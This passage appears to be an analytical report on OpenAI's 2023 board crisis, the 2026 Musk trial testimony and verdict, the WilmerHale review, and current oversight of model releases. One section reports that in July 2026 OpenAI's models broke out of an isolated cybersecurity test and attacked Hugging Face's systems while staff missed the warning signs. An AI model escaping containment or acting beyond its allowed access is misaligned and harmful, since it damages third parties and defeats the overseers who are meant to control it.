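During the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about the proposal, under which Anthropic would also take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then had a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic expressed "excitement", as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but it also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

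Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive. When the transcript became public, Toner called this part false. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reports that she wrote she "wasn't the one" who made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. In her own deposition, however, she said of the discussions, which also covered making Dario Amodei chief executive, "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options."

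The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because someone who hates an idea will tend to interpret a colleague's willingness to consider it as support. They still differ on who arranged the call, which Sutskever never claimed to know.

Questions from OpenAI's lawyers hint at a different motive for the firing, namely that Toner preferred a competitor. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and about its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy also asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

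The evidence for this theory is weak. The document that dismissed Altman named Murati as his replacement, an odd choice if the directors were planning to hand the company to Amodei. The merger talks took place after the firing, when executives were warning that OpenAI might collapse, and seem much more improvised than planned. Sutskever's actions are also hard to reconcile with the theory. He wrote the memo, wanted Altman gone before anyone asked him for screenshots, and opposed the merger.

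### The employee letter

OpenAI's lawyers put the employees' letter into evidence on 6 May as exhibit DX 1046. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reports that at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed it by 21 November 2023, and Field gives a later figure of more than 750. In demands that DailyAI reproduced, the signatories wrote that they might join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless both men got their positions back, the board appointed two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and every current director resigned.

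The letter also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the gist of this. He said that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her wording as even more direct. Her answer is defensible, because the charity's duty was to humanity and not to its subsidiary. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be true, but he thought it was definitely not true that weekend. Few things a director could have said would probably have frightened the staff more.

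The letter is weak evidence about Altman's candor. In the passages that reporters quoted, the signers attack the board's competence and the way it acted, but do not say that Altman had been honest with the directors. Most of the signers were in no position to know whether he had been, because they hadn't seen Sutskever's memo and the board's announcement gave no examples.

They also had strong reasons to sign whether or not Altman had misled anyone. They stood to lose their jobs, their colleagues and a great deal of money. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the staff, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost at least $25 billion, according to messages that Heath published. Spread over 770 people, that would be more than $30 million each.

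Murati's signature, the first on the letter, is the best reason not to read the letter as a verdict on the allegations. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence against Altman, and she repeated her criticism under oath after leaving the company, so she evidently didn't think that signing meant taking any of it back.

The letter is some evidence that Altman did not treat most employees badly, since more than nine in ten wanted to go on working for him. It is weaker evidence against the charge that he misled directors and pitted senior executives against each other, because an ordinary engineer could have worked at OpenAI for years without seeing either.

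Altman's return depended on Microsoft as well as on the staff. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman came back, and had vetoed at least two of them. He described this input as suggestions, but Microsoft was offering to hire OpenAI's entire workforce and could expect the directors to take its suggestions seriously.

### Sutskever changes his mind

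On Monday 20 November Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He also signed the letter threatening to quit unless the whole board, including himself, resigned. Early that morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was for real this time, she told him Sutskever had signed.

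Sutskever said in his deposition that he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had not foreseen this because he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about Altman either way.

Sutskever may instead have reversed his position on the firing to protect his own money. He had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares that weekend, and they would have been worth very little if the staff had left. He testified that he was not concerned about losing them. We can't separate a wish to save the company from a wish to save his shares, because whatever destroyed the company would also have made the shares worthless. Either way, he reversed himself because of what the firing was about to do to OpenAI, not because he had learned that Altman was honest.

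Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified in person on 11 May 2026, Reuters reported. At his deposition, he had guessed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. Both would give him reason to go easy on Altman. He runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, which might incline him the other way, but he also helped OpenAI's defense by testifying that Musk had never negotiated special promises in return for his donations.

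Sutskever confirmed that his memo had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and he told the jury that a company is unlikely to achieve anything ambitious if its executives have wrong information, as WIRED reported. He had come to regret the firing, but he did not withdraw the accusation that had led to it in his deposition or in the reported parts of his live testimony.

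## The reply from Altman, OpenAI's current board and the outside law firm

Altman has a serious defense, much of it from other people. The old board fired him without hearing his side. The law firm WilmerHale then interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded his conduct had not required the board to remove him. The new board, including Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him less than four months earlier, unanimously backed him as chief executive.

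Altman's explanation is that he and the directors misunderstood each other, which is plausible for many of the incidents. A chief executive talks to dozens of people a day about half-settled matters, and some of what he tells them will turn out to be wrong. Directors who no longer trust him may remember the errors as lies. But the explanation has to account for particular incidents, and Altman's reported testimony contains very little about them.

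### "Are you completely trustworthy?"

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman on 12 May 2026 by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government, or "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. Few people are completely trustworthy, and an unqualified yes would have invited Molo to produce a counterexample.

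Molo then asked Altman whether the jury should believe him, and whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied. Molo named the accusers, including Sutskever, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, and brought up Ronan Farrow's article in The New Yorker. Field and Lopatto reported that after more than ten minutes of this, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on. They described Altman as soft-spoken, confused and apparently hurt, and much milder under questioning than Musk had been.

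A list of accusers was a poor way to test Altman's honesty, because some of them got their information from one another and the Amodeis run a competitor. Altman could also answer them all at once by saying that he disagreed and was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". If Molo had asked what OpenAI's legal department had told him about GPT-4 Turbo, Altman would have had to give an account that Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, could confirm or contradict.

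After court, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called Musk's case "character assassination" and said that Altman had had "no real opportunity to defend oneself" against Molo (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That's a fair complaint about the cross-examination, but Savitt questioned Altman both before and after it, and could have gone through the directors' accusations one by one. In the press accounts, he asked about the firing and the OpenAI Startup Fund, but not about GPT-4 Turbo, the Deployment Safety Board or the words Altman had allegedly attributed to McCauley. Savitt may have judged, probably rightly, that the jury didn't need the details to decide a case about Musk's donations, but his choice left the directors' most specific charges without a specific answer.

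Molo raised a few narrower points, including Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman didn't mention that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he used to run. He confirmed in court that he holds this interest. Altman could say that "no equity" was true in the usual sense, and the omission hardly matters if the interest is tiny. But it resembles what the directors complained about, because his statement was accurate as far as it went but left out something the senators would have wanted to know.

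Molo also produced a message from 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. "Your stated reasons have changed," they wrote. Altman told the jury that he had been thinking of running for governor of California at the time. The message is more interesting than most items on Molo's list because Brockman has been Altman's closest ally at OpenAI ever since. But the founders were in a tense negotiation, and people who suspect a colleague's motives in that setting may still trust him with other things.

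Molo's weakest point was about Tesla. He accused Altman of lying that day about Musk's wish to make OpenAI part of Tesla, because Altman had been unsure about it at his deposition. Altman asked to see more of the transcript for context, and Molo refused. Emails from 2017 and 2018 show that Musk and his staff promoted such a plan, so what Altman told the jury was true.

### Altman's account of the firing

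Altman said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not say why. He said he was completely shocked. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it. He recalled telling them, "This is a terrible way to execute it."

Wang reported that Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal". He considered going to Microsoft, where he thought he would have an easier life and make a lot of money. Instead he agreed to return if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a "stable" one that "would work with me". The demand was natural for someone who had just lost his job without warning, but it also meant that Altman helped set the terms for choosing the people who would look into the suspicions about him.

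If the directors gave Altman no examples, he could not have answered their accusations in November 2023. That excuse is much weaker for his testimony in May 2026. Toner had described several incidents on a podcast two years earlier, the court had unsealed parts of the depositions in January, and the jury had watched the recordings the week before he testified. When Altman said he was not aware of what his accusers had said, he may have meant that he hadn't followed their testimony closely. It's hard to believe that his lawyers had not told him the main accusations.

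His answers vary a good deal in how much they can establish.

| Subject | Altman's answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he is trustworthy | He believes so | General |
| Former colleagues' testimony that he misled them | He was not aware of it and did not agree | General denial |
| Whether the board fired him for lying | No; there was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust | Denial of intent |
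| The OpenAI Startup Fund | He held it temporarily for tax reasons and received no money from it | Specific denial that he profited |
| Deals with companies he had invested in | He disclosed his interests and recused himself | Specific, and supported by evidence about Helion |
| His indirect interest in OpenAI | He has one | Concession |
| GPT-4's enhancements, the test in India, GPT-4 Turbo and McCauley's supposed words | None reported | |

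Altman's answer about the Startup Fund shows what a better defense might have looked like, because it could be checked with tax lawyers and against the fund's accounts. He said he served as general partner, the role that controls a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". This addresses the suspicion that he was making money from the fund, but not the complaint about his silence.

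Altman's most important concession was about the board's power over him. Molo played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". Altman called this "its own kind of governance failure". When Savitt questioned him again, Altman pointed out that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That's legally accurate, but the directors rehired him while almost the whole staff was threatening to leave. He and his accusers therefore agree that the board could not control him, though this has no bearing on whether he was honest with the directors.

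### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned in November 2023, he told employees that D'Angelo, Bret Taylor (a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce) and Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary) would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Only Taylor and Summers ended up on the committee that ran it, which was sensible because D'Angelo had voted for the firing and the investigators needed him as a witness.

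The committee interviewed several law firms, and on 8 December OpenAI announced that it had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The lawyers questioned former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and examined the complaints people had brought to the old board and other issues they identified themselves. Since the old board had relied heavily on Sutskever's memo, the lawyers almost certainly had a much better basis for judging Altman than the directors had when they voted.

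On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings and put Altman back on the board. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Companies often adopt such measures after a crisis, but these would have helped with some of the old board's complaints, such as not knowing who owned the Startup Fund.

| What WilmerHale found | How it helps Altman | Why the directors could still be right about his honesty |
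|---|---|---|
| A "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board led to the firing | Misunderstandings can destroy trust | So can false statements |
| The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" | He was not fired for building something dangerous | They objected to what he told them about safety reviews |
| Worries about how fast OpenAI was moving, its money or what it had told investors, customers and partners did not cause the firing either | There was no hidden financial scandal behind the firing | They complained about his statements to directors and executives |
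| The board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons | Little | The reason it gave was his lack of candor |
| The board acted within its "broad discretion" | Little | They were entitled to dismiss him |
| His conduct "did not mandate removal" | A responsible board could keep him | A board may keep a chief executive who has misled it |

WilmerHale also criticized the old board for acting hastily and without a full inquiry. But Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the directors "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). OpenAI did not use those words in its written summary. The finding supports Toner and McCauley because it implies that the directors did not make up a complaint about candor to get rid of Altman for some other reason.

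The finding about removal is the one Altman's supporters have the best reason to cite, since one might expect a harsher conclusion if the lawyers had found clear proof that he had lied to the board about something important. But very little obliges a board to fire anyone. Directors who catch a chief executive in a lie can still decide that he is too valuable to lose, or that a warning is enough. "Did not mandate removal" is therefore a low standard, and Altman could have met it even if several of the accusations were true.

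The summary also leaves out any finding on whether Altman was candid, although the old board had publicly accused him of not being so. If WilmerHale had concluded that he was candid, OpenAI would have had every reason to publish that, because it would have helped him more than anything it did publish. So the firm probably either found the evidence mixed or never set out to decide the question. The omission also suggests that the firm didn't conclude he had lied, but that inference is weaker because the people who wrote the summary had little wish to announce such a finding about their chief executive.

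The finding about product safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony. McCauley agreed under oath that three incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board had contributed to her decision. In all three, Altman was accused of misreporting or omitting something about a review, and neither she nor Toner claimed that the product had turned out to be dangerous. WilmerHale was therefore right on a narrow reading, but it's a little artificial to separate honesty from safety here. A false statement about a safety review is worse than one about an office lease because safety matters more, and it would surely have alarmed the directors more.

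### What Taylor and Summers told Toner and McCauley

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. On a podcast that month, Toner said that after she published her October 2023 paper, Altman "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board, as Fortune (2024) reported. She added that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him by then.

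Taylor and Summers answered in The Economist within days. They did not accept the two women's account of events at OpenAI, and wrote that both had given "ample input" to WilmerHale. They regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" that the firm had examined thoroughly. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) described the dispute as one over whether AI safety worries had made the firing necessary.

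If the dispute was about product safety, Taylor and Summers had the stronger case, because they could quote WilmerHale's finding on it. But Toner's main complaint was that Altman had lied to the board, which the finding doesn't cover. Taylor and Summers didn't write that WilmerHale had looked into the alleged lies and found none.

The two directors were more specific about ChatGPT, writing that OpenAI had released it as a research project and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. This amounts to a tacit admission, since they had access to the review and wanted to rebut Toner, yet they offered an excuse for not telling the board instead of denying it.

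Taylor and Summers also said that in six months of "nearly daily contact" they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. They had probably seen more of him in that time than most outside directors see of a chief executive in years, and after the events of November they had good reason to watch him closely.

But directors can't easily tell whether someone is keeping things from them. The old directors learned about the test in India, and about who owned the Startup Fund, only by chance. Until then, Altman might have seemed forthcoming to them too. He also had an unusually strong incentive to be open with the new board, having just lost his job over the issue, so even if Taylor and Summers were right about those six months, he may have become more candid only after he was fired.

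The two sides did agree about one thing. Taylor and Summers shared the former directors' view that AI needs effective regulation, Reuters reported.

### Could Taylor judge Altman impartially?

McCauley had doubts about Taylor, partly because he had told D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a very long time. Some of Taylor's statements support her doubts. On 29 November 2023, before his committee had hired a law firm, he told employees that the board was "thrilled" that Altman, Murati and Brockman were "back together leading the company". He was about to oversee an inquiry into whether one of those three had deceived the previous board, though a new chairman would also want to calm the staff after such upheaval. In a message the same day, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis.

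Some facts support Taylor's side. He and Summers pointed out in 2024 that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, though that board had little choice about whom to accept. Taylor also hired outside lawyers rather than conducting the inquiry himself. The summary includes some findings that were probably unwelcome to Altman, such as that the old board had described its reasons accurately.

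D'Angelo's support is probably better evidence for Altman than Taylor's. D'Angelo had been on both boards, had seen Sutskever's memo and was not one of Altman's friends on the old board. He presumably joined the unanimous vote of confidence in March 2024. But a director can think a company needs its chief executive without believing he told the truth, especially after watching the company nearly collapse without him. In the trial coverage, D'Angelo does not explain why he came to support Altman again.

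Taylor testified on 11 May as OpenAI's first witness. Lopatto (2026) reported that he told the jury OpenAI was "decidedly not profitable" and discussed a deal with Reddit. He also described who sat on OpenAI's boards, according to Courthouse News. The coverage doesn't mention any testimony from him about Altman's candor since 2023, the WilmerHale review or McCauley's doubts, so his 2024 article with Summers remains his clearest public statement on Altman's openness.

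Jurors may also have wondered about Taylor's attitude to Musk. Taylor chaired Twitter's board in 2022, when the company sued to make Musk go through with buying it.

### What OpenAI kept back

The summary does not describe any incident. OpenAI did not publish the interviews, the documents, a list of the allegations that WilmerHale examined, or the firm's conclusion on each. The summary came from Taylor and Summers's committee, which was WilmerHale's client, so the public has never read anything about the review in the firm's own words.

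There may be no full report to publish. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted one and OpenAI had withheld it. But according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, the inquiry never produced a written report. In its own description, OpenAI says only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times, which fits the later account better. If there was no written report, the other directors may have had to rely largely on what Taylor and Summers told them about the findings.

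Companies sometimes avoid written reports because an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain them. Musk had filed his first suit against OpenAI about a week before the summary came out. That risk is a legitimate reason to keep legal advice private, but OpenAI could still have told the public which accusations it believed.

Zilis told the jury that the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened was "more concerning than anything else" about the aftermath of the firing. Her closeness to Musk doesn't matter much here, because anyone can read the summary and see how little it contains. But she blamed the wrong party, because a law firm can't publish what it learns in confidence without its client's permission, so the decision was OpenAI's.

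Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reported that a magistrate judge in Musk's lawsuit had ordered OpenAI to give his lawyers documents about Altman's firing, agreeing that they were relevant to his claims. The order did not make those documents public, but the depositions and messages that later came out through the case contain the names, dates and details of conversations that OpenAI had left out of its summary.

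No fuller version of WilmerHale's findings seems to have come out at the trial or since. The public still can't tell whether the firm asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, or how Kwon answered.

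## The nonprofit expert, the verdict and oversight of releases today

Toner and McCauley told the jury what they had wanted from Altman, and David Schizer, a Columbia law professor hired by Musk's lawyers, testified on 7 May about what any nonprofit board should want from its chief executive. If the jurors accepted his standards, the directors' complaints would look less like a personal falling-out and more like evidence that Altman had failed to do his job.

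### What a board should demand

Schizer said that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. They can't judge a chief executive by the profits he makes for owners, so they need good information about whether he is advancing the mission. Schizer had himself run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years.

Schizer's opinions about OpenAI all depended on assumptions. Molo described events that he expected to prove, and Schizer said how a board should view them if they had happened. Schizer had no firsthand knowledge of what Altman had told anyone, so his testimony can help show how serious it would be if Altman had misled the directors, but not whether he did.

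For example, Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. But a juror who believed Murati's testimony that the model did get a review had to reject the first assumption. The second, that Altman had made a false statement, had much better support. Schizer would presumably have objected to that alone, since he said "You don't want to be known as a liar" in answer to another hypothetical, according to Field and Lopatto.

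Much of Schizer's testimony was about money. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return. This was awkward for Musk, because Zilis had voted for the 2023 deal, and Toner and McCauley were on the board at the time. If Schizer was right, the directors who complained that Altman didn't tell them enough had approved OpenAI's largest deal up to then without asking enough questions.

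### How the defense challenged him

Schizer had never testified as an expert before. He charged $1,500 an hour, the same as for his consulting work, and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, which works out at 200 to 250 hours. Musk's lawyers chose him and decided which facts he should assume, which is a stronger reason to doubt him than his fee, since parties normally pay their experts and his account of directors' duties was fairly conventional.

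Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, suggested that Schizer was unqualified because he knew nothing about AI technology and could not put a value on OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's directors are responsible for. That is a good answer about directors' duties but a weaker one about the Microsoft deals, because it is hard to show that the nonprofit got too little without valuing what it gave away.

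Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI couldn't pursue for lack of money, and Schizer said it could have had more if the board had done its job. A lawyer for OpenAI then asked whether Columbia, Schizer's university, was neglecting education and research because it earns about $2 billion a year from hospital operations and more than $1 billion from tuition. Lopatto found this question more effective than the attack on Schizer's expertise.

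On 13 May the defense called two law professors of its own. Daniel Hemel of New York University said that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, and John Coates of Harvard said that growing $60 million into $200 billion was very rare, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

All of this concerned OpenAI's structure and wealth. In the trial coverage, no defense expert argued that a chief executive is allowed to give directors incomplete information about safety. OpenAI did not need to argue this, because Altman denied deceiving the board and never claimed a right to do so.

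### Closing arguments

In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo returned to Altman's credibility. He told the jury, "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," Bloomberg Government reported.

Molo's logic was wrong. The defendants could win even if no one believed Altman, either by showing that Musk had sued too late or because Musk failed to prove that he had attached conditions to his donations.

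Sarah Eddy replied for OpenAI that all the documents and "every other important witness" supported Altman, and that no other witness supported Musk. She had a strong case on the donations, because Zilis had conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, had testified that he had heard of no conditions. "Even the mother of his children cannot back his claims," Eddy said, according to KTVU. She was presumably talking only about the donations. Her claim about the witnesses would be plainly false if it covered Altman's candor, because Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all accused him of some kind of dishonesty.

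The reported closings therefore made little use of what the directors said about Altman. Molo needed the jurors to distrust Altman in general, and Eddy needed them to remember what Zilis had conceded about Musk. Neither lawyer discussed the Deployment Safety Board or who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund in the reported portions of the closings.

### The verdict of 18 May

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May 2026 and took less than two hours. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had brought his claims after the statute of limitations expired. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the case. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she also said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, which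 was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed, because she had told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would clear Microsoft too.

Musk had two to three years to sue, depending on the claim. He sued in August 2024, so even the longer limit reached back only to August 2021. OpenAI argued that any harm to him occurred before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. By then OpenAI had announced its for-profit company and taken Microsoft's first investment, and Musk had stopped donating.

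The verdict did not decide whether Altman was candid with the board. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline for suing and never reached the allegations themselves. They could have found that Musk sued too late whether or not they believed Toner's and McCauley's testimony.

Their testimony could hardly have affected the jury's answer, because most of the incidents they described took place between late 2022 and November 2023, too late to bear on whether Musk should have sued over events before 2021. Zilis's old messages may have mattered more. OpenAI's lawyers argued that she had kept Musk informed after he left the board. If she had, his delay in suing was harder to explain. But the jurors gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether they relied on those messages.

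The speed of the verdict shows that the jurors found the deadline an easy question. It doesn't show that they trusted Altman, or that the accusations against him would have succeeded if the deadline hadn't applied. Even a verdict for Musk would have been about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the evidence from Altman's accusers was only one part of that case.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. No ruling on an appeal seems to have been reported since. If Musk wins one, it will probably revive his claims without deciding them, and a court could then hear the evidence about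 Altman again.

### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI's structure has changed a great deal since 2023. The rules for overseeing its releases now come partly from its own policies, which it can revise, and partly from commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation, and can remove them. It keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can give up. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets, but model releases are not among the decisions listed as needing approval.

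The Safety and Security Committee, made up of nonprofit directors, can make the company reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee's chairman, Carnegie Mellon University AI researcher Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. Delaware secured matching commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

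A group of OpenAI managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for advanced models. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says that the company's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. That framework adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels.

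The newest rules are in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. That July, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, which seems to make its involvement optional. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

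| Who | Part in a major release | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (managers) | Recommends safeguards | No, it advises |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendations | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee (nonprofit directors) | Oversees these decisions and has a right of approval on safety and security | Yes |
| The company's board | Must put the mission first on safety and security | Presumably, as the company's board |
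| The full nonprofit board | No stated right to advance notice of a release | Only through the committee, or by replacing the company's directors |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Get notice of major changes to OpenAI's structure, not of releases | Not directly |
| Outside testers | Test the most capable models | No such power announced |

Two other recent OpenAI announcements don't add anyone with the power to approve a release. On 16 November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star", but it is about training models, not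 releasing them.

### Would these rules have helped the old board?

The November 2026 rules would have helped most with GPT-4 Turbo. They require a safety review before every frontier model release, so a chief executive would find it harder to claim that the lawyers had waived the review. A test like the one in India should also need a review, at least if OpenAI treats a partner's public test as a release.

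The commitments to the two states might not have made any difference to ChatGPT, because they don't require managers to tell the whole nonprofit board about a release in advance. The committee's right of approval covers only "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it defines those words, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of OpenAI's critics, pointed out in September. So managers could decide that a free preview of an older model raised no new safety question, and directors could again learn about it from Twitter.

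The directors' main complaint was that they depended on Altman for information, and the new rules solve only part of that problem. Kolter must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are told about safety and security. This stops managers from informing the company's board and leaving him out. But if managers tell the directors nothing, or something false, this requirement doesn't entitle him to anything more. In the dispute over the three enhancements to GPT-4, the old directors needed a way to see the Deployment Safety Board's own records. Kolter's committee can ask for such records and hold up a release until it gets them, which gives it much more leverage than the old directors had after a model was out.

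An employee who knows of a safety breach also has a better option now than stopping a director in the corridor, as someone did with McCauley. OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose making an incident public. But the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of managers, settles any disagreement about whether to publish it.

Altman is now the only executive on either board, so management alone can no longer deadlock the directors, as it could in 2023. But no rule prevents staff from following a dismissed chief executive to Microsoft or elsewhere.

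### Evidence that directors use their powers

The best evidence comes from Kolter, who testified for OpenAI on 12 May. He said that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. In the passages of the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he reported no pushback from the company. He also told the jury that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

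Kolter has an obvious interest in showing that his committee works, and he didn't say in the quoted passages which models he delayed or why. But he gave a specific number under oath, and OpenAI's critics count the testimony in the company's favor. None of the three former directors described the old board delaying a single model. (Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he can't say anything firsthand about what Altman told his predecessors.)

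The July attack on Hugging Face is a less encouraging test. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI then took about a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

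Toner and McCauley accused Altman of not passing on what he knew, but in this case the managers themselves seem not to have understood what was happening. Even a candid chief executive can't warn directors about something he hasn't noticed. The models also did the damage before any release, so a power to halt releases would not have been enough. The November rules do require a review before models move from research to use by employees, but the July attack began in the research stage, before that review would apply.

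The committee may also lack the means to check what it is told. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Molo told the jury that the nonprofit had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. Still, it's an odd way to describe a body that has the final say over whether a dangerous model is released.

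As of September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. This overlap makes it harder to withhold information from the nonprofit's directors, since they hear whatever the company's board hears, but it also means that they are mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had promised California that by late October 2026 it would have at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit board, but it had not named one by September. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

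The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public either. The California attorney general was due to receive a copy and can take a dispute over the agreement to court, so OpenAI can't simply ignore its promises. But the public can't read the contract to learn which releases need the committee's approval or what managers must tell it before it decides.
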